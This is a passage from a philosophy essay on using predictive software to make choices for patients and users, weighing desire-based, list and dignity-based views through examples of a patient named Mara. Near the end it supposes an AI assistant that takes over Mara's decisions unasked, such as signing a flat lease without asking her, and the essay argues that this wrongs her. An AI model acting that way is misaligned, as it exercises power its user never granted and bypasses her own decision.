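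A desire theorist would have no complaint left. Mara gets the treatment she would have chosen. If she would have hated the idea of software reading her email, that is one more desire, and a perfect predictor would take it into account. (A hedonist could still object that the treatment she would have chosen will make her miserable, but he would have the same objection if she had chosen it herself.)

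People who value the exercise of agency have none to protect in this case, because Mara cannot exercise it. They would insist on waiting only if she might be able to decide for herself in time. If she is likely to wake on Thursday and the decision can wait until Friday, a prediction made on Tuesday is no reason to go ahead without her.

On a dignity-based view of the kind Darwall defends, it matters whether Mara authorized the method. If she did so in advance, the doctors are carrying out her decision. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a design study, 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care. The study didn't measure the agent's accuracy, but someone who trains an agent for this purpose and then appoints it has given it her authorization, which an analysis of her old emails could not do. If Mara forbade the predictor,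 her doctors should not use it, even though her brother is more likely to get the answer wrong. If she never considered the question, nobody has her authorization, including her brother. Someone still has to decide, and the person with legal authority doesn't wrong her by consulting the best available evidence of what she would have wanted.

So dignity and well-being lead to the same conclusion for most unconscious patients, but to different conclusions for the patient who said no, if the welfare theorist counts only her desires about treatment.

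### When the patient can answer

Now suppose Mara is awake and competent, in hospital with a painful knee. She can have a drug that stops the pain but makes her drowsy, or one that leaves her alert but a little sore. She will need the evening to decide. The software correctly predicts that she would choose to stay alert, and a nurse adds that drug to her drip at noon without asking her.

Mara gets what she would have chosen, several hours sooner. If she has no desire to make the choice herself, a desire theorist has to call this an improvement. A list theorist who thinks choosing is good for her in itself can count a small loss, but has to weigh it against an afternoon of pain. On a dignity-based view, the nurse has wronged her. If Mara were unconscious, the same prediction would substitute for an answer nobody could get, but here the nurse could have asked her. Even if an opinion poll were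 never wrong and officials knew who would win an election, they still couldn't cancel the election and swear in the winner.

The division is wider if Mara is also a worse judge than the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 choices her brother would pick the option that best fits her values 70 times, Mara 80 times and the software 95 times. A desire theorist who counts only well-informed desires can compare all three scores and let the software decide, unless Mara's wish to decide is strong enough to make up the difference. On a dignity-based view, only her brother and the software should be compared this way, because only they are trying to find out what Mara would choose. Mara is making the choice herself, so her answer may be unwise but can't be a wrong guess about what she has decided.

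Schwan's theory of decision-making capacity helps explain why hospitals rarely notice this conflict. Respect for autonomy includes a concern for sovereignty and a concern for authenticity, meaning that a choice should fit the person's commitments. Schwan argues that capacity matters because it is a sign that the two concerns agree. A competent patient usually chooses in line with her values, so a doctor who does what she says satisfies both. A predictor that applied her values more accurately than she does would make the two conflict more often. They already conflict in the needle case when the patient is competent. Giving the injection to a patient in a coma honors her values and causes her no distress, but giving it to a competent patient who is refusing it is paternalism.

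Many competent patients would rather not decide. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* cites a study of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions, 69 percent of whom agreed that they preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor. Defenders of a dignity-based view can let any of them hand the choice to a doctor or to software. But the nurse can't conclude from this figure that Mara has done so. Nor would it help if the software predicted that Mara would have agreed to let it decide, since that is just another prediction. Predicted permission may be the best anyone can get for a patient in a coma, but relying on it for Mara avoids asking someone who is able to answer.

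### Predicting Mara's choices

When the assistant takes over Mara's decisions unasked, it uses something like substituted judgement, even though she doesn't need anyone to decide for her. This is also harder to justify than using the predictor, which is meant to give patients what they would have chosen. The assistant gives Mara what she will approve of in ten years, and it is useful mainly because that often differs from what she would choose today.

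An assistant that only anticipated Mara's choices would be easier to defend. Suppose it knows that she will spend Saturday viewing flats and pick the one by the canal, so it signs that lease on Wednesday. She hates viewing flats and would happily have let it choose if it had asked. She gets the home she would have picked and loses nothing she values. If she still has a complaint, it must be that the decision was hers to make, whatever she would have chosen. The complaint may be minor, and some people will doubt that she has one. I think she does, because the assistant could have found out in ten seconds whether she wanted its help, and it assumed a power over her housing that she had never given it.

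Ballantyne and Style suggested a better use for the medical version, which also suits Mara's assistant. The software could draft a person's advance directive while she is still competent, and she could then correct and approve it. This would save her most of the work, and signing the draft would make it her decision, provided she read it first.

Mara will also sometimes be unable to answer, even though she is competent in general. If a landlord wants a reply within the hour while she is under anaesthetic for her knee, she is in the same position as any other unconscious patient, and the assistant may reasonably act on its best prediction of what she would choose. It should pay a refundable deposit to hold the flat and leave the lease for her to sign when she wakes up.
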